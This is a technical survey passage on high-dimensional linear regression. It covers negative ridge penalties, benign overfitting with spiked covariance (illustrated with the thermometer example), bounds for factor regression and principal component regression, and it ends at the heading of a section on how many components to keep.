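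A negative λ enlarges the interpolator's coefficients instead of shrinking them. Ridge regression can be written as β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y, and this formula still works for negative λ as long as −nλ is below the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. In the earlier example of a single data point with features (1, 2) and response 5, XXᵀ is 5. With λ = −1 the coefficients become (1.25, 2.5), and the fit predicts 6.25 at the training point, above the response of 5. As λ approaches −5, the coefficients grow without limit.

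### Feature noise as a penalty

Hastie and colleagues trace the idea that noise in the inputs works like a ridge penalty to Webb (1994) and, in a more explicit form, to Bishop (1995), whose title was *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. Tikhonov regularisation is a general name for penalties of the ridge type. For linear regression the argument is short. Add independent noise u, with mean zero and variance v, to each feature of a data point. The prediction changes by uᵀb, which has mean zero and variance v‖b‖², so the squared error averaged over the noise is

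(y − xᵀb)² + v‖b‖².

Training on many noisy copies of each data point therefore amounts to ridge regression with penalty v.

In the latent space model each data point comes with only one draw of the noise. The averaging takes place over the features instead. Write Z for the n × d matrix of hidden vectors and U for the n × p matrix of feature noise, so that X = ZWᵀ + U. Now keep n and d fixed and let p grow. Since WᵀW = (pμ/d)I, the latent part of XXᵀ/p is (μ/d)ZZᵀ. The products of latent and noise terms average out to zero. The diagonal entries of UUᵀ/p are averages of p squared noise terms and tend to 1, while the off-diagonal entries tend to 0. Hence

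XXᵀ/p → (μ/d)ZZᵀ + I.

In the same way, Xx₀/p tends to (μ/d)Zz₀ for a new point x₀ with hidden vector z₀. Substituting both limits into the ridge formula, and allowing λ to grow with p, gives the prediction

z₀ᵀZᵀ(ZZᵀ + kI)⁻¹y, with k = (d/μ)(1 + nλ/p).

This is ridge regression on the hidden variables, with penalty k when the loss is the sum of squared errors (λ is the penalty when the loss is their average). For the minimum-norm interpolator, k = d/μ, so an analyst who applies no penalty and never sees the hidden variables still ends up with a penalised regression on them. Noisier features have a smaller μ and therefore a heavier penalty. As p grows, the effect of any fixed λ vanishes, and only a λ proportional to p changes the limit.

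In the thermometer example, d and μ are both 1, so k = 1. Averaging infinitely many readings gives the exact temperature z, and regressing heating power on z gives an estimated slope of Σzy/Σz². The interpolator's slope is Σzy/(Σz² + 1). With ten days of data, Σz² is about 10, so this slope is about 9 per cent smaller. The interpolator fits the rest of the training data using the measurement errors, which do not recur on a new day, so that part of the fit adds nothing to the new prediction.

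### When no penalty is exactly right

The limit makes it possible to calculate the best penalty. Suppose θ has length r and a random direction, so that each of its d coordinates has variance r²/d. The best ridge penalty on the sum of squared errors is the noise variance divided by this coordinate variance, which is dσ_ξ²/r². The direction does not matter here, because the hidden variables are isotropic and the expected risk is the same for every θ of length r. Setting k equal to dσ_ξ²/r² and solving for λ gives

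λ = (p/n)(μσ_ξ²/r² − 1).

So the interpolator needs no explicit penalty when r²/σ_ξ² = μ, that is, when the response is exactly as noisy a measurement of the hidden variables as an average feature. If the response is cleaner than that, a negative penalty is better, and if it is noisier, a positive one is. With r = 1, μ = 1 and 20 data points per latent variable, the limiting values are:

| Response noise variance σ_ξ² | Best λ divided by p/n | Excess risk at λ = 0 | Excess risk at best λ |
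|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.0031 | 0.0005 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.0144 | 0.0130 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.192 | 0.173 |

This qualifies the finding that λ → 0 is best even with noisy responses. Hastie and colleagues considered only penalties of zero or more, so λ → 0 was the lowest end of their range. Their noise was also weak, since σ_ξ = 0.1 corresponds to the first row of the table, where the noise variance is a hundredth of the signal variance. In the limit, the best negative penalty cuts the excess risk to about a sixth. With a noise variance of 4, a positive penalty is best for any number of features.

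The limit can also be a poor approximation even when p is much larger than n. At p = 10n, UUᵀ/p is still far from the identity, with eigenvalues from about 0.47 to 1.73. Some of the noise in the training responses then reaches the predictions through the noise directions, and extra shrinkage reduces it. For σ_ξ² = 0.01, by the exact formula, the best λ changes from positive to negative just above γ = 9. At γ = 10 it is −0.3, but it lowers the total test error by less than 0.1% compared with λ = 0. For σ_ξ² = 0.25, the sign changes only near γ = 140. At γ = 10 the best λ is then about 9, and it reduces the total error from 0.298 to 0.281.

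### Negative penalties in real and simulated data

Real data first drew attention to negative penalties. In *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) used the activity of 3,116 genes in the livers of 64 rats to predict ten clinical chemistry measurements. The work began with a question Kobak asked on a statistics forum in February 2018. With 50 randomly chosen genes, the cross-validation error (from fitting on part of the data and testing on the rest) was lowest at a clearly positive penalty for every measurement. With all 3,116 genes, the error was lowest at the smallest penalty tried for five of the ten measurements, and for four others a penalty near zero gave an error close to the minimum. Kobak and colleagues saw the same effect in other genomic data sets.

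They reproduced the effect in a simulation with 64 data points, in which all features are equally correlated and have equal coefficients. In the notation of the latent space model, there is one latent variable and μ is 0.1. The explained part of the response has ten times the variance of the noise. The best penalty was positive for p = 50, 75 and 150, and negative from about p = 600. At p = 1,000 it was −150 on the sum of squared errors, which corresponds to λ = −2.3. With these settings, the formula for T gives a best penalty of −151, where the total test error is only about 1 per cent lower than at zero.

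Kobak and colleagues added columns of pure noise to a regression to show that surplus features cause the effect. They proved that with q added columns, whose random entries each have variance c/q, the predictions of the minimum-norm fit converge to those of ridge regression with penalty c as q grows. The proof uses the same averaging as above, since the added columns contribute cI to XXᵀ. In a simulation with 50 real features and 64 data points, where the best penalty was 31, adding about 200 such columns came very close to the ridge result. They then fixed the variance of each added column at 1, so every new column increased the total shrinkage. The test error was lowest at a certain number of columns, and beyond roughly that number the best explicit penalty was negative. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) derives a similar rule for added noise features: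 the best explicit penalty is the best total penalty minus the penalty the noise already adds.

Kobak and colleagues also gave a proof that, in their simulated model, the best penalty cannot be positive when p goes to infinity with n fixed. They examined the slope of the risk at λ = 0 and neglected one term because it was smaller than the others by a factor of 100 in their simulations. In the notation used here, that factor is r²/σ_ξ² divided by μ. The term does not shrink relative to the others as p grows, so it can be ignored only when the response is much cleaner than the features. Keeping it makes the slope change sign at r²/σ_ξ² = μ, as in the calculation above.

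Their last experiment shows that a negative penalty can make the test error diverge. They predicted the value of a handwritten digit from 2,000 random nonlinear features of its pixels, using 100 training sets of 64 images each. In 80 of the sets, the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ was above 100, and the average test error was lowest at a penalty of about −80, with the loss written as a sum of squared errors. In the other 20, the smallest eigenvalue was as low as 40, and the error diverged where the penalty cancelled it. Averaged over all 100 sets, the error fell only until the penalty reached about −35.

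*On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (Wu and Xu, 2020) derives when the best penalty is negative for general covariance matrices, with n and p growing in proportion. When p exceeds n, the best penalty is negative if the signal is strong relative to the noise and the coefficients are larger along the directions in which the features vary more. It is positive if the signal is weak or the coefficients are concentrated on the low-variance directions. When p is below n, it is never negative. Earlier analyses did not find negative penalties because they assumed either isotropic features or coefficients with no preferred direction, and a negative penalty does not help in either case.

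In simulations with 300 data points and 600 features, Wu and Xu found that the best penalty was negative when the alignment was good and the response had no noise. The latent space model with the same ratio of features to data points, γ = 2, is perfectly aligned, but its best λ is 1.19 even when the response has no noise (σ_ξ = 0). The best penalty is positive because the features leave some of the response unexplained, though only 2.4 per cent of its variance.

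Wu and Xu also considered penalties that differ by direction. In many settings the best choice is to penalise each direction in inverse proportion to the expected squared coefficient along it, and this predicts better than ordinary ridge regression with any λ, positive or negative. In the latent space model, this would mean penalising the noise directions very heavily and the latent ones lightly. The analyst would have to know the latent directions or estimate them, as principal component regression does.

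### Does double descent only reflect too little regularisation?

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, argued that the peak in test error appears because the penalty is not tuned. For isotropic features, they proved that ridge regression with the best penalty never gets worse as data points are added. With the sum of squared errors as the loss, the best penalty in this setting is pσ²/‖β‖², which is always positive.

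The latent space model supports this view of the peak. With 800 features, 20 latent variables and no response noise, the error without a penalty peaks at 800 data points and is hardly lower at 1,600 than at 400. With the best penalty at each sample size, the error falls steadily, from 0.035 at 400 data points to 0.031 at 800 and 0.028 at 1,600. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) studied the best penalty and its risk for general covariances, including cases where that penalty is negative. They found that, in a certain sense, the risk at the best penalty always improves with more data.

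Tuning the penalty does not remove the advantage of having many features. With 400 data points and the best penalty, the error falls from 0.115 with 200 features to 0.064 with 400 and 0.0076 with 4,000. The interpolator's error peaks at γ = 1 because it has no penalty, while the error at large γ is low because the additional features carry information about the hidden variables. At γ = 10 the interpolator's error is within about 6 per cent of the best ridge error. In the isotropic model with r² = 5 and σ² = 1, by contrast, tuning at γ = 2 still lowers the excess risk from 3.5 to 3.1.

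### Inflating the interpolator

If the interpolator shrinks the signal too much, another remedy is to multiply the interpolator by a constant greater than one. *Shrinkage to Infinity* (Freeman, 2025) showed that this can lower the test error when the features are strongly anisotropic and p grows faster than n. The traditional approach in statistics, which dates back to James and Stein (1961), is instead to shrink the estimate towards zero.

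Inflation scales the fit equally in all directions, while a negative penalty stretches it most in the directions where the training data vary least. In the latent space model with infinitely many features, 20 data points per latent variable and σ_ξ² = 0.01, the interpolator has an excess risk of 0.0031. Multiplying the fit by the best constant, 1.052, lowers the excess risk to 0.00065, and the best negative penalty lowers it to 0.00053. Inflation does almost as well because the interpolator shrinks all the latent directions by nearly the same amount, about 5 per cent.

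Freeman's basic condition compares alignment with noise. Scale the data so that the features have an average variance of 1 and the signal xᵀβ also has variance 1. For a sufficiently weak spike (a largest eigenvalue of at most p/(32n)) and enough data, inflation helps if

βᵀΣ²β > (1 + σ²) tr(Σ²)/p,

where tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared eigenvalues and σ² is the largest variance that the response noise can have. The left side measures how far the coefficients point along the high-variance directions. The right side is what a random direction would give, increased to allow for noise. With isotropic features the left side is 1 and the right side is 1 + σ², so the condition fails. The spikes in the latent space model are too strong for this theorem when d is small compared with n, but Freeman has a separate result for spiked covariance matrices. He also warns that letting n and p grow together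 and then sending γ to infinity, as Hastie and colleagues do, can give a different answer from letting p/n grow directly. For the latent space model with 20 data points per latent variable, both routes give an excess risk of about 0.0026 for the interpolator without response noise.

### Choosing the penalty from data

The analyst does not know r, σ_ξ or μ, so all of these remedies depend on estimating the right amount of shrinkage. Hastie and colleagues recommend leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training response from a fit to all the others. A formula gives these prediction errors without n separate fits. With M = (XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹, the error at data point i is the i-th entry of My divided by the i-th diagonal entry of M. For isotropic features, they prove that the chosen penalty is asymptotically as good as the best one, provided the search is confined to a range of positive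 values that contains the best one. The formula also works at λ = 0, where the usual version becomes zero divided by zero. It holds for negative λ as long as XXᵀ + nλI stays positive definite, so cross-validation can in principle compare positive and negative penalties.

Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, propose a method that needs less computation. They estimate the coefficients and the noise level with one or two preliminary ridge fits, put these estimates into an equation that the best penalty must satisfy, and solve it by repeated substitution. In one test with 500 data points, 450 features and a noise variance of 1, the best possible penalty gave a median test error of about 1.17. Their method gave 1.23, a simpler rule based on the estimated signal-to-noise ratio gave 1.55, and the default penalty in a widely used software library gave about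 2.5.

Timmermans and Alvarez's method cannot find a negative penalty, because its equation always returns a positive number. They derive the equation for new responses at the training feature vectors, where the interpolator reproduces the training responses exactly and so shrinks nothing. The over-shrinkage appears only at new points with fresh feature noise. Their experiments also use coefficient vectors with random directions and fewer than two features per data point, and a positive penalty is the right choice under those conditions anyway.

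## Which covariance structures make exact fitting harmless, 2020 to 2026

In the latent space model, a few strong directions carry the whole signal, and many equally weak directions absorb the noise in the training responses. Real covariance matrices rarely have exactly two levels of variance, and several groups have worked out how far a matrix can depart from this structure before exact fitting does harm.

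### How weak directions absorb noise

A building with 20 rooms and 200 thermometers in each room fits the model exactly if the room temperatures vary independently. The temperatures are the latent variables, so d is 20, and there are 4,000 thermometers, so p is 4,000. Each thermometer reads one room's temperature, which makes WᵀW 200 times the identity and μ equal to 1. The covariance matrix has 20 eigenvalues of 201, one for each room, and 3,980 eigenvalues of 1. In this example, the analyst has 400 days of readings.

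The exact variance is σ²D/(n − D), where D is the sum of the squared retained shares. The shares themselves add up to n. Each strong direction has a share close to 1, and together these use up about d of the total. The rest, nearly n, falls equally on the p − d weak directions, so each of them has a share of about n/(p − d). The squares of these small shares add up to only n²/(p − d). Hence D is about d + n²/(p − d), and when D is small compared with n,

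variance ≈ σ²(d/n + n/(p − d)).

The term d/n is the usual error from estimating d coefficients from n noisy responses, and n/(p − d) is the added error from fitting the training noise exactly. Each data point has its own vector of feature noise along the weak directions, with a squared length of about p − d, and any two of these vectors are nearly perpendicular. To reproduce an error ε_i in response i, the fit adds about ε_i/(p − d) times the i-th noise vector to the coefficients. The sum of these n additions has a squared length of about nσ²/(p − d). A new data point has variance 1 along every weak direction, so the additions change its prediction by a random amount with that variance.

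For the building, the approximation gives 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 times σ², and the exact value is 0.158. It is poor just above the interpolation threshold, where D is not small compared with n, and improves as p grows:

| Features p | d/n + n/(p − d) | Exact variance divided by σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.563 | 1.047 |
| 2,000 | 0.252 | 0.297 |
| 4,000 | 0.151 | 0.158 |
| 40,000 | 0.060 | 0.057 |

The calculation assumes that the weak directions all have equal variance. If instead 40 of the 3,980 weak directions held half of their total variance, each of the 40 would have an eigenvalue of about 50 and each of the others about 0.5. The 40 would be too strong to absorb noise harmlessly. The fit would have to estimate them as it does the latent directions, and the variance of the fit would rise from 0.158σ² to 0.257σ². A general theory needs a rule for which directions count as strong and a way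 to count weak directions with unequal variances.

### Effective rank

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, supplied both. They order the eigenvalues of Σ from largest to smallest, remove the k largest, and define two effective ranks of the remainder:

r_k = (s_{k+1} + … + s_p)/s_{k+1},

R_k = (s_{k+1} + … + s_p)²/(s_{k+1}² + … + s_p²).

If the remaining eigenvalues are all equal, both ranks equal the number of remaining directions. If a few are much larger than the rest, both ranks are smaller. With 1,000 eigenvalues of 1 and 3,000 of 0.1, for example, r₀ is 1,300 and R₀ is about 1,640, although there are 4,000 directions. R_k is never smaller than r_k.

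The number of strong directions, k*, is the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant larger than 1 that depends only on the tails of the feature distribution. In the building example, r_k stays below 40 until all 20 large eigenvalues have been removed, then jumps to 3,980, about ten times the sample size. So k* is 20, as long as b is below 10. In the altered example with 40 intermediate directions, the jump comes at k = 60, and counting 60 strong directions gives a variance of (0.15 + 0.10)σ² = 0.25σ², close to the exact value of 0.257σ².

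Bartlett and colleagues assume that the best prediction is linear in the features and that the features are a linear transformation of independent variables with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution (sub-Gaussian variables). If k* is at least a certain fraction of n, the expected excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator is at least a constant times σ². Otherwise the noise contributes, up to constant factors in both directions,

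σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

For a two-level spectrum, this expression is the approximation above. An upper and a lower bound agree, so a small value of the expression guarantees a small variance and is required for accurate prediction from noisy data.

In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2020), a sequence of covariance matrices is benign if three ratios tend to zero as n grows. The first is k*/n, where k* is the number of strong directions, each of which adds about σ²/n to the error. The second is n/R_{k*}, where R_{k*} is the effective rank of the remaining weak directions. It must vanish because the noise in n responses has to spread over many more than n weak directions. According to *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023), a large effective rank makes it possible to "evenly spread out the cost of overfitting". The third is r₀/n, the total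 variance of the features divided by n times the variance along the strongest direction. If it is large, the weak directions shrink the estimated signal along the strong ones too much.

In the building example, r₀/n is 0.10, k*/n is 0.05 and n/R_{k*} is 0.10. Adding thermometers reduces only n/R_{k*}. With 20 data points per latent variable, the other two ratios stay near their current values however large p becomes, so the overfitting is mild but not benign in the strict sense. The excess risk vanishes only if the number of data points per latent variable grows too.

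Few infinite-dimensional covariance matrices meet the conditions. If the eigenvalues fall off as k^(−α) with α above 1, Misiakiewicz and Montanari calculate that both k* and the effective rank of the tail are proportional to n, so neither k*/n nor n divided by the effective rank vanishes. Eigenvalues proportional to 1/k fail because their sum is infinite. Eigenvalues of the form 1/(k (log k)^a) with a above 1 fall between these two cases and do meet the conditions. Misiakiewicz and Montanari find that k* is then about n/log n and the effective rank about n log n, so both ratios fall very slowly, as 1/log n.

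The conditions are much easier to meet in large but finite dimension. Bartlett and colleagues take p exponentially decaying eigenvalues and add a small constant ε to each, which is equivalent to adding independent noise to the features. This sequence is benign exactly when p grows faster than n and the total added variance εp is small compared with n but not exponentially small. If εp were exponentially small, the noise would mask too few of the decaying eigenvalues, and k* would be comparable to n. The latent space model has the same structure, with d equal spikes in place of the exponential sequence. When the building's largest eigenvalue is scaled to 1, ε is 0.005 and εp is about 20, compared with 400 data points.

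Bartlett and colleagues conclude that benign overfitting typically occurs with a long, flat tail of eigenvalues in a high but finite dimension, and that the infinite-dimensional cases are exceptional. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) studies binary classification with the same division into a spiked part and a tail, and its results suggest that classifiers need this structure too.

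### What happens to the signal

The noise bound says nothing about how well the interpolator recovers β. For that part of the error, Bartlett and colleagues had only a rough bound, and Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Ridge Regression*, replaced it with a much sharper one. Let b_i again be the component of β along the i-th eigenvector. With no explicit penalty and k strong directions, the bias is at most a constant times

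(s_{k+1}b_{k+1}² + … + s_p b_p²) + A²(b₁²/s₁ + … + b_k²/s_k), where A = (s_{k+1} + … + s_p)/n.

The first bracket is the signal variance along the weak directions, all of which goes into the error. The second measures how well the fit estimates the strong directions, with A acting as the ridge penalty. In the building, A is 3,980/400 = 9.95, close to the exact effective penalty λ* of 9.45. In the latent space model the first bracket is zero, and for r = 1 the second is 0.0024, compared with an exact bias of 0.0023.

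The tail acts as a penalty because, as in the limit of infinitely many features, its contribution to XXᵀ is roughly a multiple of the identity. This holds when the tail's effective rank is large compared with n, because the eigenvalues of that contribution are then within a constant factor of each other.

Tsigler and Bartlett distinguish covariance matrices by how much of this built-in penalty they provide. If the eigenvalues fall so fast that their tail sum is always small compared with n times the largest eigenvalue in the tail, the bounds require an explicit penalty, but a tiny one can be enough. With eigenvalues e^(−ci) and c = n^(−1/3), the error vanishes for a penalty of order n·exp(−n^(1/3)) on the sum of squared errors. For n = 1,000 that expression is about 0.045. If the tail is heavy, a small positive penalty changes only constants.

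If the tail is extremely heavy, its contribution to XXᵀ is so close to a multiple of the identity that a negative penalty can cancel most of it. For a two-level spectrum with p much larger than n²/d, this multiplies the bias bound by about n²/(dp), while the variance stays of order σ²d/n. In the building, n²/d is 8,000, so with 40,000 thermometers the negative penalty would cut the bias bound to about a fifth. This extends the result of Kobak and colleagues on negative penalties from one spike to any number that is small compared with n.

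### Bounds for factor regression

In the building, the features and the response depend on the same few temperatures. Bunea, Strimas-Mackey and Wegkamp (2020) argue in *Interpolating Predictors in High-Dimensional Factor Regression* that this shared dependence matters as much as the eigenvalues of Σ, and they prove two contrasting results about the minimum-norm interpolator.

The negative result applies when the effective rank r₀ of the covariance matrix exceeds a sufficiently large multiple of n. The ratio of the interpolator's total test error to the error of always predicting zero then differs from 1 by at most a constant times √(n/r₀). The theorem assumes that the features are linear combinations of independent sub-Gaussian variables and that the response is sub-Gaussian, but it assumes nothing about how the response depends on the features.

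When r₀ is much larger than n, the feature vectors are nearly perpendicular and have squared length close to tr(Σ), the sum of the eigenvalues. The prediction at a new point x₀ is then roughly the sum of (x₀ᵀx_i)y_i/tr(Σ) over the training points. If each response has variance v, the prediction has variance of about vn·tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ)² = vn/R₀, which is at most vn/r₀. This is small compared with v, so the predictions are close to zero. Isotropic features with p much larger than n are the standard example, since their effective rank is p.

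In the latent space model, r₀ is p(1 + μ)/(1 + μp/d), which is always below d(1 + μ)/μ. For the building this ceiling is 40, a tenth of the sample size, so the negative result does not apply even with millions of thermometers. That changes if the thermometers are much noisier. With μ = 0.001, the ceiling would be about 20,000, and 40,000 thermometers would already make r₀ about 33 times n. The limiting penalty d/μ from the previous section leads to the same conclusion. It would be 20,000 on the sum of squared errors, against a signal of size n = 400 in each latent direction, so the fit would keep only about 2 per cent of the signal.

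Bunea and colleagues prove their positive result for the factor regression model x = Wz + u, y = θᵀz + ξ, under more general assumptions than Hastie and colleagues. The latent variables may be correlated and unequally strong, and the feature noise u may have any covariance matrix. The variables need only be sub-Gaussian, not normal. When they are not normal, the best prediction of y from x is generally not linear, so the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues does not apply. Bunea and colleagues also require n to exceed a multiple of d, and the effective rank of the noise covariance to exceed a multiple of n. The last condition guarantees that the weak directions can absorb the training noise and that the fit interpolates.

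Their bound depends on a ratio S, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the latent part of Σ divided by the largest eigenvalue of the noise part. In the model of Hastie and colleagues, S is μp/d, and for the building it is 200. When the noise covariance is the identity and the latent variables are isotropic, the total test error exceeds σ_ξ² by at most a constant times

r²p/(nS) + σ_ξ²(n/p + d/n) log n,

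with probability at least 1 − c/n for some constant c. The first term is the loss of signal from shrinkage. In the notation of the latent space model it is r²d/(μn), so it vanishes when the number of data points per latent variable grows. The other two terms are the familiar price of noise, and the logarithm buys the high probability of the guarantee. With r = 1 and σ_ξ² = 1, the building gives 0.05 for the first term and 0.90 for the others, while the exact excess over σ_ξ² is 0.17. Without the logarithm, the bound would give 0.20.

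How quickly the first term vanishes depends on W. If its entries are independent random numbers with a fixed variance, S is proportional to p. If each feature belongs to one of d clusters of similar size, as each thermometer belongs to one room, S is proportional to p/d. Bunea and colleagues assume that each latent variable has an effect of fixed size, so r² grows in proportion to d. The first term is then of order d/n in the random case and d²/n in the clustered case, so it vanishes only if there are many more data points than latent variables.

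Bunea and colleagues compare their bound on the bias with that of Bartlett and colleagues for normal variables, where both apply. If S is proportional to p, r² to d, and d to n^(3/4), their bound falls as n^(−1/4), while Bartlett and colleagues' grows as n^(1/4). For the building with r = 1, leaving out the unknown constants, the bound is about 0.31 for Bartlett and colleagues, 0.05 for Bunea and colleagues, and 0.0024 for Tsigler and Bartlett. The last is nearly exact because both it and the bias are proportional to the square of the share of the signal lost to shrinkage, and that share is about d/(μn).

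Bunea and colleagues also ran simulations in which all the dimensions grow together. In one, the number of latent variables rose from 16 to 64, the sample size from 64 to 512 and the number of features from 33 to 4,066, and the excess risk past the threshold fell towards zero. In another, they compared the interpolator with ridge regression and the lasso, which sets most coefficients to exactly zero, choosing both penalties by cross-validation. As p/n increased, the risks of ridge regression and the interpolator converged. The lasso did worse, because the best coefficient vector in a factor model gives small weights to nearly all the features.

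### The direction of the coefficients

The earlier example of equally correlated features showed that a spiked covariance matrix is not enough for the interpolator to predict well at large γ, because the signal must also lie along the spikes. Bunea and colleagues make the same point by keeping the factor model for the features but letting the response depend on the features through an arbitrary coefficient vector. The sum of the eigenvalues of Σ divided by n grows without limit as p/n grows, so the bias bound of Bartlett and colleagues can vanish only if the coefficient vector shrinks towards zero. It does shrink in a factor regression, but there is no reason to expect an arbitrary vector to do so.

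Hastie and colleagues describe the two extremes. If β spreads evenly over the eigenvectors of Σ, as a random direction does on average, the risk curve looks much like the isotropic one. If β lies along the top eigenvectors, as in the latent space model, the risk reaches its global minimum at large γ.

The exact formulas show why the spikes matter so little when β spreads evenly. Each component then has b_i² = ‖β‖²/p, and since s_i(1 − f_i) equals λ*f_i, the unscaled bias B₀ becomes (‖β‖²/p)λ* times the sum of f_i − f_i². That sum is n − D. Dividing B₀ by 1 − D/n leaves

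bias = ‖β‖²λ*/γ.

The covariance matrix affects the bias only through λ*. When p is large, λ* is roughly the total variance of the weak directions divided by n, so the bias is roughly ‖β‖² times the variance of a weak direction, which is all of the signal along the weak directions.

The table compares the excess risks in three cases, all with 400 data points, noise variance σ² = 1 and a signal variance of 5 at every γ. The two spiked cases each have 20 spikes and μ = 1, as in the building.

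| γ = p/n | Isotropic features | Spikes, β spread evenly | Spikes, β along the spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.36 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 2.52 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 4.96 | 2.66 | 0.07 |

With β spread evenly, the risk has a shallow minimum of about 2.3 near γ = 2.7 and then climbs, as it does for isotropic features with a weaker signal. The interpolator learns the half of the signal variance that lies along the spikes well, but learns almost nothing of the rest, which is spread over thousands of weak directions. With β along the spikes, the risk keeps falling as γ grows. The two spiked columns have the same covariance matrix and therefore the same variance, so their risks differ only in bias.

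The table holds σ² fixed, but in the latent space model σ² falls as features are added. With σ² fixed at 1, a classical fit on just 20 features would have an excess risk of 0.05, slightly below the best value in the last column. A global minimum at large γ therefore needs both coefficients aligned with the spikes and new features that add information about the latent variables.

Real signals will fall somewhere between the extremes, and the formulas derived in 2020 by Wu and Xu and by Richards and co-workers cover these cases. If just a tenth of the signal variance in the table lay along the weak directions, the excess risk would be 0.64 at γ = 10 and 0.59 at γ = 100, instead of 0.17 and 0.07. Adding more features would not bring it much below 0.59, because the interpolator recovers almost none of that tenth.

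### Other norms and other distributions

All of these results concern the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean length, which gradient descent finds. Adam, a widely used optimiser for neural networks that adapts the step size of each weight, tends in various settings towards the interpolator whose largest coefficient is as small as possible. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, ask when interpolators that minimise norms other than the Euclidean one overfit benignly. Earlier work on these norms had almost always assumed normally distributed features.

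They measure the size of a coefficient vector by the ℓ_m norm, the m-th root of the sum of |b_j|^m. The Euclidean length is m = 2, and m = ∞ stands for the largest absolute coefficient. They divide the features into a few signal features, which contain the whole target, and M noise features with a common variance v. All features are independent and sub-Gaussian. For m of at least 2 and a number of signal features small compared with n, their condition for benign overfitting is, up to logarithms,

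v·M^(2 − 2/m) ≪ n ≪ M,

where ≪ means "much smaller than". At m = 2 it becomes vM ≪ n ≪ M, which agrees with the conditions of Bartlett and colleagues. In units where the signal features have variance 1, the building has v = 1/201 and M = 3,980, so the condition reads 20 ≪ 400 ≪ 3,980. The requirement is far stricter for m = ∞, where vM² must be small compared with n. With the same M and n, v would have to be well below 0.000025, while for the Euclidean length it only has to be well below 0.1.

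For any choice of the signal coefficients, the noise features must fit whatever remains of the training responses. Barzilai and Shamir show that when there are many noise features, the smallest norm of noise coefficients that fit this remainder is nearly proportional to its Euclidean length, whichever of these norms the method minimises. Making the total norm small therefore amounts to making the remainder short, which means choosing the signal coefficients by ordinary least squares. The features need not be normally distributed, because each data point's noise features enter through sums over many of them and the central limit theorem applies to those sums.

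The argument weakens as m approaches 1. For m between 1 and 2, n must be much smaller than M^(2 − 2/m), so at m = 1.5 a sample of 400 requires well over 8,000 noise features. At m = 1 the argument fails. If the features are independent and each is equally likely to be plus or minus a fixed value, Barzilai and Shamir prove that for suitable noise the excess risk of the minimum-ℓ₁ interpolator grows at least as fast as σ² log n with constant probability. Earlier authors had proved that the same interpolator can overfit benignly when the features are normal. Two feature distributions with the same covariance matrix can therefore lead to opposite outcomes, which does not happen with the Euclidean norm under the conditions of Bartlett and colleagues.

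Barzilai and Shamir's theorem requires independent features, so it does not settle what happens with these other norms in the latent space model. For example, the raw readings of 200 thermometers in the same room all depend on one temperature. If the data are normal, rotating the axes to the eigenvectors of Σ makes the features independent and leaves Euclidean lengths unchanged, so the requirement is no obstacle when m = 2. Rotation changes the other norms, so the theorem does not cover the thermometer readings for any other m.

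## Regression on principal components as a rival method, 2019 to 2025

The minimum-norm interpolator uses the latent variables without estimating them. An analyst who expects the signal to lie in a few strong directions can instead estimate those directions from the features and regress on them alone. This method, principal component regression, is much older than the study of interpolation, and it raises the question of whether interpolation is necessary in the latent space model.

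### The method step by step

For features with mean zero, the analyst

1. computes the sample covariance matrix XᵀX/n;
2. takes its m eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, called the leading principal components, as the columns of a matrix V;
3. replaces each feature vector x by its m scores, Vᵀx;
4. regresses the responses on the scores by ordinary least squares, which gives m coefficients a;
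5. predicts x₀ᵀVa at a new point x₀.

The responses are not used until step 4. In the building with 4,000 thermometers in 20 rooms, the first 20 components roughly span the 20 room averages, and the regression estimates 20 coefficients instead of 4,000 from 400 days of data.

The scores are uncorrelated in the training data, so each coefficient is the covariance between that component's score and the response, divided by the component's sample eigenvalue. This eigenvalue is small for components along which the training data hardly vary, so their coefficients are unstable.

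Christensen (2024) shows in *Double Descent* that the coefficient vector of principal component regression is the minimum-norm solution projected onto the span of the retained components, and that keeping all of them returns the minimum-norm solution itself. Ridge regression multiplies the part of the minimum-norm solution along a component with sample eigenvalue ŝ by ŝ/(ŝ + λ), whereas principal component regression multiplies it by 1 if the component is retained and by 0 otherwise. The two methods nearly agree when the retained eigenvalues are all much larger than λ and the discarded ones are all much smaller.

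Economists used the method for forecasting long before machine learning researchers took an interest in it. They assumed that a few common factors drive a large set of economic indicators, and regressed the quantity they wanted to forecast on the leading principal components of those indicators. This is the factor regression model, with the components used in place of the latent variables.

Green and Romanov (2024), in *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression*, recount a dispute among statisticians about which components to keep. Several early authors advised dropping the components with small variance, and Mosteller and Tukey defended the practice by arguing that nature "can be tricky, but not downright mean". Jolliffe objected in 1982 with data sets in which low-variance components predicted the response. In the latent space model, dropping low-variance components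 is justified by construction because β lies entirely in the top d directions, but the analyst still has to find d. Bing, Bunea and colleagues (2020) proved finite-sample risk bounds for factor regression when the data determine the number of components, and were surprised to find no such guarantee in the earlier literature.

### How many components to keep

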